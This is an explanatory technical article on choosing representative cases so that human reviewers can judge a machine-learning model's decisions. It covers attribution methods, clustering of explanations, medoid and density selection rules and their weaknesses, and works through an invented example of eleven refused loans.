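# Choosing representative cases to show a human reviewer how a model decides

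## Why reviewers are shown a few cases, and how those cases are produced

A representative case is a real decision by a machine-learning model that a human reviewer reads in place of a group of similar decisions. Reviewers work this way because models make far more decisions than anyone can check. A lender's model might refuse several thousand applications in a month. A reviewer may have time to read only ten of them closely, but must still judge whether the refusals as a whole were reasonable.

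Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used "budget" for the number of explained cases a reviewer will agree to read. They also distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. People differ in which kind of trust they need. Someone refused a credit card wants the reason for that refusal, as Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, while regulators and developers want to know how the model works overall and whether it is biased. Representative cases are mainly for regulators and developers.

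An accuracy score covers every test decision, but a model can score well for bad reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier with excellent test accuracy and found that it often recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". A shortcut is a feature, like this tag, that predicts the label in the available data but has no sound link to it. Test scores often don't reveal shortcuts because the test data tend to contain the same misleading patterns as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

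Reading a few decisions at random helps only with common faults. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so ten random ones would include at least one tagged picture about 89% of the time. For a shortcut present in one case in a hundred, the figure falls to about 10%. The cases without the shortcut may look perfectly sound, because the model can't use it there. Reading many more cases would help, but Lapuschkin and colleagues describe inspecting individual explanations as laborious, and their dataset had 9,963 images. Reviewers can therefore read only a small share of the cases, so it matters which ones they are shown.

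### Predictions, local explanations and attributions

A prediction is a model's output for one input. For a loan application, the input is a list of features, such as the applicant's debt, income and postcode. The output might be a risk score, with the lender refusing applications that score above some threshold. A local explanation explains why the model made one particular prediction. Many local explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. These numbers form a vector when listed in a fixed order, so a computer can measure how far apart two explanations are.

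Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average risk score of 0.30 and gives one applicant 0.70. An attribution might divide the extra 0.40 into 0.36 for debt and 0.04 for postcode. Three methods of producing such numbers recur in this field:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with most weight on the copies closest to the original.
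- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), measures how the model's expected output moves as each feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts at the output of a neural network and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it until every input pixel has a number.

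Lundberg and Lee showed that all three share one form, a base value plus one number per feature, with a total that equals or approximates the model's output. The base differs, however. For SHAP, Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, write the rule as

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

where φᵢ is the number for feature i, f(x) is the model's output for this case, and E[f(X′)] is its average output over the training data. The numbers therefore account for the distance from the average, as in the loan example. LRP numbers add up to the output itself. In both, a positive number counts towards the prediction and a negative number against it.

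Converting attributions to shares often makes cases easier to compare. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, drop the minus signs and divide each number by the total. The applicant above then has a debt share of 0.90 and a postcode share of 0.10. This puts narrow and emphatic refusals on the same scale, but the shares no longer show whether a factor counted for or against the applicant. They would be the same if the postcode had counted in the applicant's favour, at −0.04.

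Attributions don't directly measure a model's inner workings. In their survey of explanation by example, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that researchers have questioned how well attributions capture what happens inside a neural network. If the attributions are wrong, groups built from them will be wrong too, however carefully someone picks the representatives.

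### From every decision to a verdict on the group

The full procedure has six steps.

1. A program computes an attribution for every decision, including the ones no person will read.
2. A clustering method puts decisions with similar attributions into the same group, or cluster.
3. A selection rule picks one or more real cases from each group as its representatives.
4. The reviewer sees those cases, usually with their explanations.
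5. The reviewer records a judgement on each, for instance that the reasons for a refusal were acceptable.
6. Someone extends that judgement to the members of the group that nobody read.

The second step works on explanations because outcomes alone are too coarse. Every refused loan has the same outcome, but the refusals may well have come about in different ways, and a reviewer wants to know whether they did. On simulated data, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two clusters of cases with similar predictions but distinct reasons for them. Which cases count as similar depends on the chosen distance between vectors, so a different distance can produce different groups.

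For the third step there are two common notions of a group's middle. The centroid is the average of the group's vectors. Lin and Fukuyama summarise their clusters this way, averaging the SHAP vectors and plotting the result. The trouble for a reviewer is that the centroid need not match any real case, so there may be no file to open. The medoid is always a real case: it is the member m of a group C for which the total distance

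Σ d(m, x), summed over every x in C,

is smallest. (Two members can tie.) Ibrahim and colleagues use medoids to summarise their groups. A representative need not be a medoid, though. Any real case that a reviewer reads on behalf of a group counts as one, including a random member or an extreme one, and some methods, such as the one Ribeiro and colleagues pair with LIME, pick a set of cases for a whole model without forming groups first.

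Published methods cover different parts of this sequence. Lin and Fukuyama's workflow consists of training the model, computing SHAP values, plotting, running a cluster analysis and interpreting the clusters. It does not include a verdict on any member of a cluster. Whether the last two steps of the sequence are safe depends a good deal on what the reviewer wants the representative for.

### Describing, testing and deciding

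The most modest use of representative cases is to describe a group. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with two features, A and B, where only A was informative for half the cases and only B for the other half. They trained a small neural network and grouped its attributions for 2,000 test cases. The medoid of one group, which contained 953 cases, had 93% of its attribution on A. The medoid of the other, which contained 1,047, had 95% on B. These two cases and the group sizes give a fair picture of how the network decides. When the researchers made A the informative feature in 75% of cases, the group for A contained 72% of cases, an error small enough to do little harm to a description.

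Reviewers can also use a representative case to check whether the model's reasons are sound. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One case like this shows that the model has a problem, even if the case isn't typical. A case where the model's reasons were acceptable is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the rest of the group may not be like it.

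The most demanding use is to decide what to do about every member of a group. A lender might uphold or reopen all the refusals in a group after reading only one. Delzer and Bender applied group decisions to training images. Several methods for correcting a model need a label on each image recording whether the shortcut is present, and labelling by hand is often infeasible. They therefore clustered the images using spectral relevance analysis, which groups LRP explanations, and gave every image in a cluster the same label. They report that the clustering worked poorly when the features were complex or when some kinds of image were very rare. Any image in the wrong cluster then gets a wrong label, which the correction method uses.

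A representative case has to meet the strictest standard when a reviewer uses it to decide a whole group, because every member must resemble it in whatever respect the judgement depended on. Similar attributions do not guarantee that. Two refusals may both rest almost entirely on debt, but the lender may have recorded the debt wrongly in one of them. A reviewer who reads only the accurate file, finds debt a fair reason and upholds the group also upholds the mistaken refusal. The attributions would not reveal the error, since the model used the wrong figure in the same way as the right one. The error is also unlikely to be found later, because the representative was chosen to spare the reviewer from reading the other files.

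### Other examples that reviewers may see

Several other techniques also explain models through examples, and they use overlapping terms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes prototypes as a small set of typical training cases that justify a decision by their similarity to the case being decided. They are sometimes accompanied by criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent poorly. *Alike Parts* (2026) notes that prototypes can either explain one prediction, through the most similar training cases, or summarise a whole model. Poché and colleagues add that most methods choose prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes give an overview of the dataset but reveal little about the model's reasons.

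Nearest neighbours are the training cases closest to one input. A doctor who asks why a model flagged a scan might see the three most similar scans from the training data. Some versions measure closeness between attributions, the same data used in the grouping described above. These versions still address only one decision, and the neighbours of an odd case may also be odd.

Influential training examples are the ones whose removal would most change the model or one of its outputs. They can be very poor representatives, because a representative is chosen for its similarity to other decisions. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, point out that the training documents with the highest influence estimates tend to be outliers that affect many different outputs, and that they often repeat one another. Nobody can read thousands of training documents,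 so a reviewer has to be shown a selection here too. The researchers compared selections of 1 to 25 documents, scoring each selection by how well it accounted for the output, and found that common selection rules often did worse than picking at random.

Some models have prototypes built in. Poché and colleagues give the example of ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a new image with prototypes it learned in training and computes the class from the similarity scores. Changing one of these prototypes can therefore change a prediction. In contrast, someone picks the representatives of a group of loan refusals after the model has made its decisions, so a different pick would not change any refusal.

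### Eleven refused loans

A small invented example helps compare ways of grouping and choosing cases. A lender's model has refused eleven loans. It uses only two features, the applicant's debt and postcode. Both count towards refusal in all eleven cases, so converting the attributions into shares doesn't hide any difference in sign. The reviewer considers debt a proper reason to refuse a loan but has doubts about postcode.

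| Loan | Share on postcode | Share on debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Because the two shares add up to 1, the postcode share alone is enough to place a loan. Loans with equal shares, such as 2, 3 and 4, are still applications from different people, and their debts and postcodes may differ. A real reviewer could read all eleven files, but the list is this short so that anyone can check a chosen case against the cases it stands for.

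## Grouping decisions by the reasons behind them

A program can group decisions by their inputs, outputs or attributions, and the results often differ. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income or who lives in certain postcodes. Applicant A has debt of 41% and lives just outside one of those postcodes. Applicant B has debt of 39% and lives a street away, inside that postcode. Grouping by inputs puts them together because their applications are almost the same, and grouping by outputs does too because the model refused both. Grouping by attributions separates them, because the model refused A for debt and B for postcode. A reviewer who accepts debt as a reason but doubts postcode needs to see these cases separately.

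Attributions can also group cases that look different. An applicant with debt of 90% and a much higher income looks very different from A, but the model refused both because of their debt.

Both patterns appear in Lin and Fukuyama's experiments. They simulated 1,500 cases with ten features and three classes. The class depended mostly on the signs of two features. Cases where both were positive belonged to one class, cases where both were negative belonged to another, and cases with opposite signs belonged to the third, so there were two ways to reach the third class. A plot of the raw data showed no groups, while the SHAP values formed four, one for each combination of signs. The opposite happened with real patient records. The raw data split cognitively normal people into two groups by their number of copies of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Their SHAP values formed a single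 cluster because the variant contributed about equally to the model's predictions in both groups.

The same records contained two clusters of Alzheimer's patients that grouping by outputs would have merged, because their average predictions were almost identical. In one cluster, a clinical interview score contributed 1.91 on average towards the Alzheimer's prediction and a short cognitive test contributed 0.22. In the other, the interview score contributed 0.57 and the cognitive test 1.21.

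Clustering SHAP values doesn't always work much better than clustering the raw data. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) compared the two on sensor data for aerospace maintenance. Clusters of SHAP values scored at most 0.03 higher on measures such as homogeneity, and at most 0.01 higher when only five of the eighteen sensors were available. But homogeneity measures agreement with existing labels, so it gives little indication of whether the clusters separate different reasons.

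### Comparing rankings of features

Ibrahim and colleagues' method, Global Attribution Mapping, converts each attribution into shares, as in the table of eleven loans, and then ranks the features in each case by share. It treats two cases as similar if their features come in the same order. The researchers prefer this to k-means, a common clustering method that compares vectors by straight-line distance, because they want the comparison to use the order of the features as well as their sizes.

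They offer two ways to measure the difference between cases a and b. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of feature i in the two cases, and let wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, so that a feature has a large weight only if it matters in both. The weighted Kendall distance is

Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over every pair of features i and j that the two cases rank in opposite orders.

The weighted Spearman distance uses the gap between a feature's ranks, r, in the two cases:

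Σ wᵢ(rₐ(i) − r_b(i))², summed over every feature i.

The Kendall version examines every pair of features, so it becomes slow when there are many features. The Spearman version is faster and tends to make differences between cases more pronounced.

Loan 6 has shares of 0.80 on debt and 0.20 on postcode, and loan 7 has the reverse. Each feature's weight is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The features are in a different order in the two loans, so the Kendall distance is 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 and the Spearman distance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Loans 1 to 6 all have debt first and postcode second, and loans 7 to 11 all have the reverse order, so both distances are zero between any two loans in the same set.

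The clustering step is K-medoids, where K is the number of groups:

1. The program picks K attributions at random as provisional medoids.
2. It assigns every other attribution to the nearest medoid.
3. It recalculates the medoid of each group.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

For K = 2, the grouping with the lowest total distance puts loans 1 to 6 in a debt group and loans 7 to 11 in a postcode group, as a reviewer would hope. But the Kendall distance between loans 1 and 11 is only about 0.0023, less than a tenth of the distance between loans 6 and 7, even though the reasons for loans 1 and 11 differ more. This happens because the product wᵢ is small whenever a feature dominates one case and barely matters in the other.

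Ibrahim and colleagues describe the Kendall version as a proper distance metric, which would mean that the direct distance between two loans can never exceed the total distance through a third. But loan 6 is at distance 0 from loan 1, and loan 1 is at distance 0.0076 from loan 7, while loan 6 is at distance 0.0256 from loan 7. The six debt loans are also all at distance 0 from one another, so they tie for medoid. Having only two features makes the problem worse, because there are only two possible orders. With more features the ranking carries more information, but ties and small products can still occur.

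Using shares discards the sign of each feature's contribution, and this loss matters more to a reviewer. A group can mix applicants whose postcode counted against them with applicants whose postcode helped them, and no choice of representative can correct that.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Images need a different approach because they have thousands of pixels, and a given pixel has no fixed meaning across images. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group heatmaps, which are LRP attributions displayed as images.

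1. The program computes a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to one small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. It builds a similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a point with links to its nearest neighbours.
4. It computes a matrix called the graph Laplacian, along with that matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
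5. It uses the eigenvectors to give each heatmap new coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering method such as k-means on those.

In the third step, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave every link a weight of 1. Delzer and Bender describe a graded alternative, in which the link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ has weight exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). The weight falls as the heatmaps become less alike, and σ controls how quickly.

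The Laplacian is L = D − W. Here W is the table of link weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with each point's total weight. To see why it reveals groups, give every point i a number vᵢ. Then

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over every linked pair.

This sum is zero only when each pair of linked points has the same number. If the graph has two parts with no links between them, the points in one part can have a different number from those in the other, and the sum will still be zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate parts, and the matching eigenvectors show which points belong to which part.

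The eleven loans make a small enough graph to check this. Link any two loans whose postcode shares differ by at most 0.10, with a weight of 1. Loans 1 to 6 are then all linked to each other, except for loans 1 and 6. Loans 7 to 11 are all linked to each other, except for loans 7 and 11. No link joins the two sets. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the two zeros correspond to the debt group and the postcode group. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the Laplacian in practice, so that they could compare sets of different sizes.)

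Delzer and Bender point out that the original paper gives no reason for choosing spectral clustering over other methods. They suggest that one advantage may be that it can find irregularly shaped groups, which k-means would handle badly if applied directly to the heatmaps.

The raw horse photographs formed one cluster, while the heatmaps from the classifier that relied on copyright tags formed several. Two of those clusters reflected reliance on the tag, one for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape-format, presumably because the tag fell in a different part of the grid in each format. Someone still had to look at the two clusters to see that they shared a reason.

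Any distance that compares heatmaps cell by cell has this problem. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, a neural network classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but its SHAP values formed clear clusters for only four of the ten digits, because the same pen stroke covers different pixels in different images.

Aligning heatmaps before grouping them can help, but it may also remove information a reviewer needs. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) grouped heatmaps of brain scans before and after warping them to a standard brain shape. For a network trained to concentrate on brain tissue, the groups corresponded to patients and healthy controls only after warping. For another network of similar accuracy, the unwarped heatmaps formed groups that reflected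 the outline and volume of the brain, and warping merged them. The researchers caution that warping may hide cases where a model relies on position. The aligned groups would therefore be the wrong ones for a reviewer looking for that fault.

### How many groups

K-medoids and k-means both need someone to specify the number of groups. Two common aids are the eigengap and the silhouette score.

An eigengap is a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next when they are listed in ascending order. Real groups are seldom completely separate, so the low eigenvalues are usually close to zero rather than exactly zero. If a faint link of weight 0.1 joined loans 6 and 7, the second eigenvalue would rise from 0 to about 0.04. The next would still be about 3, so the gap would still indicate two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the limits of using eigengaps with points drawn from four overlapping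 bell curves. When the curves were narrow, four eigenvalues were zero and a clear gap followed. The gap was still clear at twice the width, but at four times the width it no longer showed the number of curves.

The silhouette score measures how well each case fits its group. For one case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

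s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the case is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The average over all cases is the score for the whole grouping. If the distance between two loans is the difference in their postcode shares, the debt and postcode groups score 0.91. Splitting the postcode group into loans 7 and 8 and loans 9 to 11 lowers the score to 0.75, so two groups have the better silhouette score.

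Ibrahim and colleagues used the silhouette in this way on a standard dataset of iris flowers. Three groups scored 0.95, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the three predicted species with one exception, so grouping by reasons gave almost the same result here as grouping by outputs. The silhouette cannot show that all the cases belong together, because it requires at least two groups to compare. The eigengap can. For the horse images, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

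Reading a list of eigenvalues for each class takes time. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to image collections with many classes and called the number of clusters a critical decision. They made several clusterings of each class, scored how well separated the clusters were in each, and averaged the scores. A reviewer can start with the classes that have high averages. This way of choosing classes doesn't rely on a single number of clusters, but a reviewer who wants one representative per cluster still has to choose a number. More recent work on brain scans, including *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), still uses the original approach of choosing the number with the largest eigengap.

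Other methods don't require the user to choose the number of groups directly. Lin and Fukuyama used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can treat stray cases as noise, but its settings still affect how finely it divides the data. A finer setting on their simulated cases produced five groups instead of four. The two new groups had very similar explanations and differed mainly in one minor feature. Both groupings seem defensible, but the extra group is worth having for a reviewer only if that feature could change the verdict, because each additional group takes up some of the limited number of cases the reviewer can examine.

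### Clustering SHAP values in practice

Recent studies of tabular data often cluster SHAP values. Lin and Fukuyama's workflow, for example, uses XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. It plots cases with UMAP, which tries to keep similar cases close together in two dimensions, and clusters them with HDBSCAN. Unlike Global Attribution Mapping, the workflow keeps the signs of the SHAP values.

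UMAP can show clusters that aren't there, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* warns, so well-separated clusters in a plot are weak evidence of distinct reasons. Reviewers also need attributions from the same model that made the decisions. Lin and Fukuyama instead divide the data into parts, compute the SHAP values for each part from a model trained on the others, and average over repeated runs. That makes sense for studying a disease, because it reduces the influence of noise, but a lender has to answer for the particular model used to refuse the loans.

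The choice of model can greatly change the groups. The same comparison used a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network trained on Alzheimer's records. All three were between 91% and 93% accurate, although the network's figure came from a smaller set of patients with complete records. The tree's SHAP values formed many small clusters, which matched the endpoints of its branches. The XGBoost values formed several subgroups within each diagnosis. The network's values showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, with a separate cluster for healthy people. Choosing representatives from a continuous progression is awkward because any boundary across it is arbitrary, and cases just on either side will be nearly the same.

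Even models of the same type can rely on different features. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Models at opposite ends of the range of settings differed by 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy but ranked different genes highest. One gene was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits at one end, and in none at the other. If a lender retrains its model, its earlier groups of decisions may no longer apply, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

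### Choosing a distance

The distance measure determines which differences between explanations count. The table below compares applicant P with three others. The debt and postcode columns show signed attributions, and cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

| Applicant | Debt | Postcode | Straight-line distance from P | Cosine distance from P | Weighted Kendall distance from P |
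|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

P's nearest neighbour is S by straight-line distance and Q by cosine distance, while Q and R tie for nearest by weighted Kendall distance. Cosine distance would suit a reviewer who cares about the balance of reasons, because it preserves the signs but ignores how emphatic a refusal was. Straight-line distance would suit one who wants to keep narrow refusals apart from clear ones. The Kendall distance depends on which reason came first, so it separates P from S but not P from R.

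*Clustered Calibration* (2025) clusters SHAP values, among other representations, using squared cosine distance. It gives each case a degree of membership in every cluster, whereas most methods assign each case to just one. It does this to correct a model's probabilities, but degrees of membership could also be useful in review. For example, if a refusal belongs almost equally to the debt and postcode groups, neither group's representative describes it well.

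### Dependence on the explainer

Different explanation methods can produce very different groups from the same kind of data, as an artificial test by Ibrahim and colleagues shows. Half of the cases in the test depended on feature A and half on feature B, and grouping them by their LIME attributions produced nearly equal groups of 953 and 1,047.

The researchers then tried Integrated Gradients, which compares a case with a baseline input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the straight path between them. This gave a group of 610 cases with 89% of the attribution on A, and a group of 1,390 with 99% on B. The first group was missing about 390 cases that belonged in it. The data offered no natural baseline, so the researchers had searched for one on which the network's prediction was neutral. They report that the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline. LIME's results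 also depended on one of its settings, but only slightly.

LIME's grouping looks closer to the truth, because the network could hardly have reached 99% accuracy without using A in one half of the cases and B in the other. We can tell only because the researchers generated the data and knew which of the two mattered in each case. A lender has no such knowledge about its refusals, so it would have two groupings with clear medoids and no obvious way to tell which was better.

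Explanations of credit models show similar disagreements. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently. Owning a home, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh for SHAP. Such differences matter for any distance based on ranks. Two ways of computing SHAP values can also disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, which is for tree-based models, assigned negative effects to several middle and older age bands, while KernelSHAP, which works with any model, put them much closer to neutral.

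Small changes to the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) took a fixed model trained on census records and replaced each person's exact age with a representative value for an age band. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people studied, while 45% to 94% kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP values. LIME's attributions changed less in relative terms, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers ran the method again. Groups built from LIME's attributions could therefore change between runs even if the lender changed nothing.

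*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. One may compare a case with an average applicant, while another compares it with a blank input. According to the paper, a disagreement reveals an unstable method only if the baseline and other settings were the same. That seems right, and it partly weakens the evidence against Integrated Gradients from the test above. The reviewer still has to choose the comparison that fits the question under review. For a refused loan, an average approved applicant may be a more sensible baseline than an input of zeros, which would describe someone with no debt and no address.

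### What remains unsettled

There is no agreed way to show that one grouping is better than another. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that attributions have no known correct answer to check against. The silhouette and the eigengap can't settle the question, because both take the distance as given. Under the weighted Kendall distance, the debt and postcode groups get a perfect silhouette score of 1, compared with 0.91 under the simple difference in shares. The score is higher because the weighted Kendall distance discards all the variation within each group, which is not a good reason to prefer it.

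It is also hard to tell whether the groups are real, because k-means will divide any data into as many groups as someone requests, even if the data has no structure. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that clustering heatmaps provides no statistical test for the whole dataset, and proposes a technique that does. But that technique compares how several models rank regions of an image, so it doesn't sort individual decisions into groups.

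One way to check the groups is to repeat the grouping with another explainer, another distance measure or a slightly different number of groups, and see which cases stay together. *XALIGN* uses explanation methods similarly, treating agreement between them as support for a pattern and disagreement as a reason for caution. Agreement is not proof, since two methods can make the same mistake. But if a refusal moves from the debt group to the postcode group when the explainer changes, it is worth reading individually, whatever the representative of either group looks like.

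## Picking one case to stand for a group

After grouping its decisions, a lender needs a rule for choosing a case from each group for a reviewer to read. The common rules all pick a "typical" case, but they define "typical" differently and can pick different cases. The table below applies five of them to the eleven refused loans, treated as one group, as they would be if the lender grouped its decisions by outcome. In the formulas, C is the group, n is the number of cases in it, μ is its centroid and d is the distance between two cases, which for the loans is the difference in postcode share.

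| Rule | Formula | Work for n cases | What "typical" means | Choice among the loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | μ = (1/n) Σ x, over every x in C | One pass through the cases | The average of the group | A share of 0.46, which matches no loan |
| Real case nearest the centroid | The m in C with the smallest d(m, μ) | n distances | Closest to the average | Loan 6 |
| Medoid | The m in C with the smallest Σ d(m, x) | n(n − 1)/2 distances | Closest to the other cases overall | Loan 6 |
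| Densest region | The m in C with the most cases x for which d(m, x) ≤ r | n(n − 1)/2 distances | Has the most close neighbours | Loans 2 to 5 tie, for r = 0.05 |
| Highest score | The m in C with the largest q(m) | n scores | Best on whatever q measures | Loan 11, if q is the postcode share |

### The middle of the eleven loans

In each of the eleven refusals, one factor has at least 80% of the attribution, so the model never gives debt and postcode roughly equal weight. However, the postcode shares add up to 5.10, and their mean of 0.46 on its own suggests that it does.

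The medoid is loan 6, with a postcode share of 0.20. Its total distance to the other loans is 3.90, with 0.50 to the five other debt-driven loans and 3.40 to the five postcode-driven ones. It is also the real loan nearest the mean. But loan 6 is the least typical of the debt-driven loans. Its total distance of 0.50 to the others in that group is the largest of the six, compared with 0.20 each for loans 2, 3 and 4. It is the medoid of all eleven because it is the debt-driven loan closest to the postcode-driven ones.

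Choosing a medoid for each group separately gives a more sensible result. Loans 2, 3 and 4 tie for medoid in the debt group, and loans 9 and 10 tie in the postcode group. The same loans are nearest to the two group means, which are 0.12 and 0.88.

The medoid and the case nearest the mean often coincide, and a short identity shows how they are related. For straight-line distance,

Σ d(m, x)² = n · d(m, μ)² + Σ d(x, μ)², with both sums over every x in C.

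The last term is the same for every case m, so the case nearest the mean has the smallest total squared distance to the others. The medoid has the smallest total distance without squaring, so faraway cases have less influence on which case is chosen.

The middle of a set of feature rankings can also be a ranking that no real case has. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang, 2025) gives an example with four rankings of five items, each one swap of neighbouring items away from the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That order has a total distance of 4 swaps to the four rankings, but it isn't one of them. The four rankings are two swaps from one another, so each has a total of 6 and all four tie for medoid. When attributions tie like this, a program needs another rule, such as a random draw, to choose which file to open.

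Some methods use similarities instead of distances. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), which groups test items for language models, defines a cluster's prototype as the item with the highest total similarity to the other members. This is the medoid if distance is one minus similarity. The paper also scores how typical each item is, scaling the scores so that the prototype of a large cluster scores higher than the prototype of a small one. Plain medoid selection doesn't indicate cluster size, so a reviewer can't tell whether a case represents a thousand refusals or five.

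### Density and scores

The densest-region rule depends on the radius r. With r = 0.05, loans 2 to 5 have four neighbours each, so the rule picks an ordinary debt-driven loan. With r = 0.60, it picks loan 6, which then has six neighbours because the radius is just wide enough to include loan 7. With r = 0, the rule counts exact duplicates, according to the documentation for *dissrep*, a function in the TraMineR statistics package. Loans 2, 3 and 4 would then tie.

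An outlier has little effect on this rule because it adds nothing to the neighbour counts of distant cases, but the densest region may contain only a small part of the group. The density-peaks method described in *Clustering* (2022) addresses this by also measuring how far each case is from the nearest case in a denser region. The user then picks cases that have both high density and a large distance. With r = 0.05, loans 8, 9 and 10 have three neighbours each and are at least 0.70 from any loan with more. Loan 1 also has three neighbours, but a denser loan is only 0.05 away. This indicates a second peak among the postcode-driven loans, so the reviewer can tell that one case won't be enough.

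*Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) gives some indirect support for choosing typical cases when a reviewer will see only a few. It found that typical examples were more useful for training a model when people could label only a few, while earlier work had favoured uncertain examples when people could label more. The study measured how well a model learned from the labels, so the finding may not carry over to people judging a model.

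The highest-score rule can use many different scores. TraMineR's *seqrep* can rank sequences by likelihood, based on how often one state follows another, and pick the most probable. A lender might pick the refusal with the highest risk score. Computing the scores usually takes little compute, but the effect of outliers depends entirely on which score is used. Ranking by risk score makes the most extreme applicant the representative. That may suit a reviewer who is looking for faults, but the reviewer will learn little from that case about the rest of the group.

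### Sensitivity to outliers

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of cases that must be changed to move its result arbitrarily far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, studied it because attackers can distort some neural networks by adding false links between data points. One bad case can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the group grows. The medoid's breakdown point approaches one half, the best possible value.

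Suppose five refusals have postcode attributions of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, before any conversion to shares. The mean is 0.03, and the medoid is the case at 0.03. If a data error turns 0.05 into 5, the mean rises to 1.02 and the real case nearest to it is the one at 0.04, the highest of the correct values. If a second error turns 0.04 into 1, the mean rises to 1.21 and the nearest real case is the one at 1, which is an error. The medoid remains the case at 0.03 throughout. Choosing the real case nearest the mean therefore gives the reviewer a file to open, but only limited protection from outliers.

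Nienkötter and colleagues prove a related result for a wide range of data, including rankings, text strings and graphs. They study the generalised median, which has the smallest total distance to the cases but need not be one of them. Its breakdown point is at least one half under any distance metric. This guarantee fails in most ordinary spaces if the distance is squared. The proof also doesn't cover the weighted Kendall distance that Ibrahim and colleagues use, because that distance isn't a metric, as we saw with loans 1, 6 and 7.

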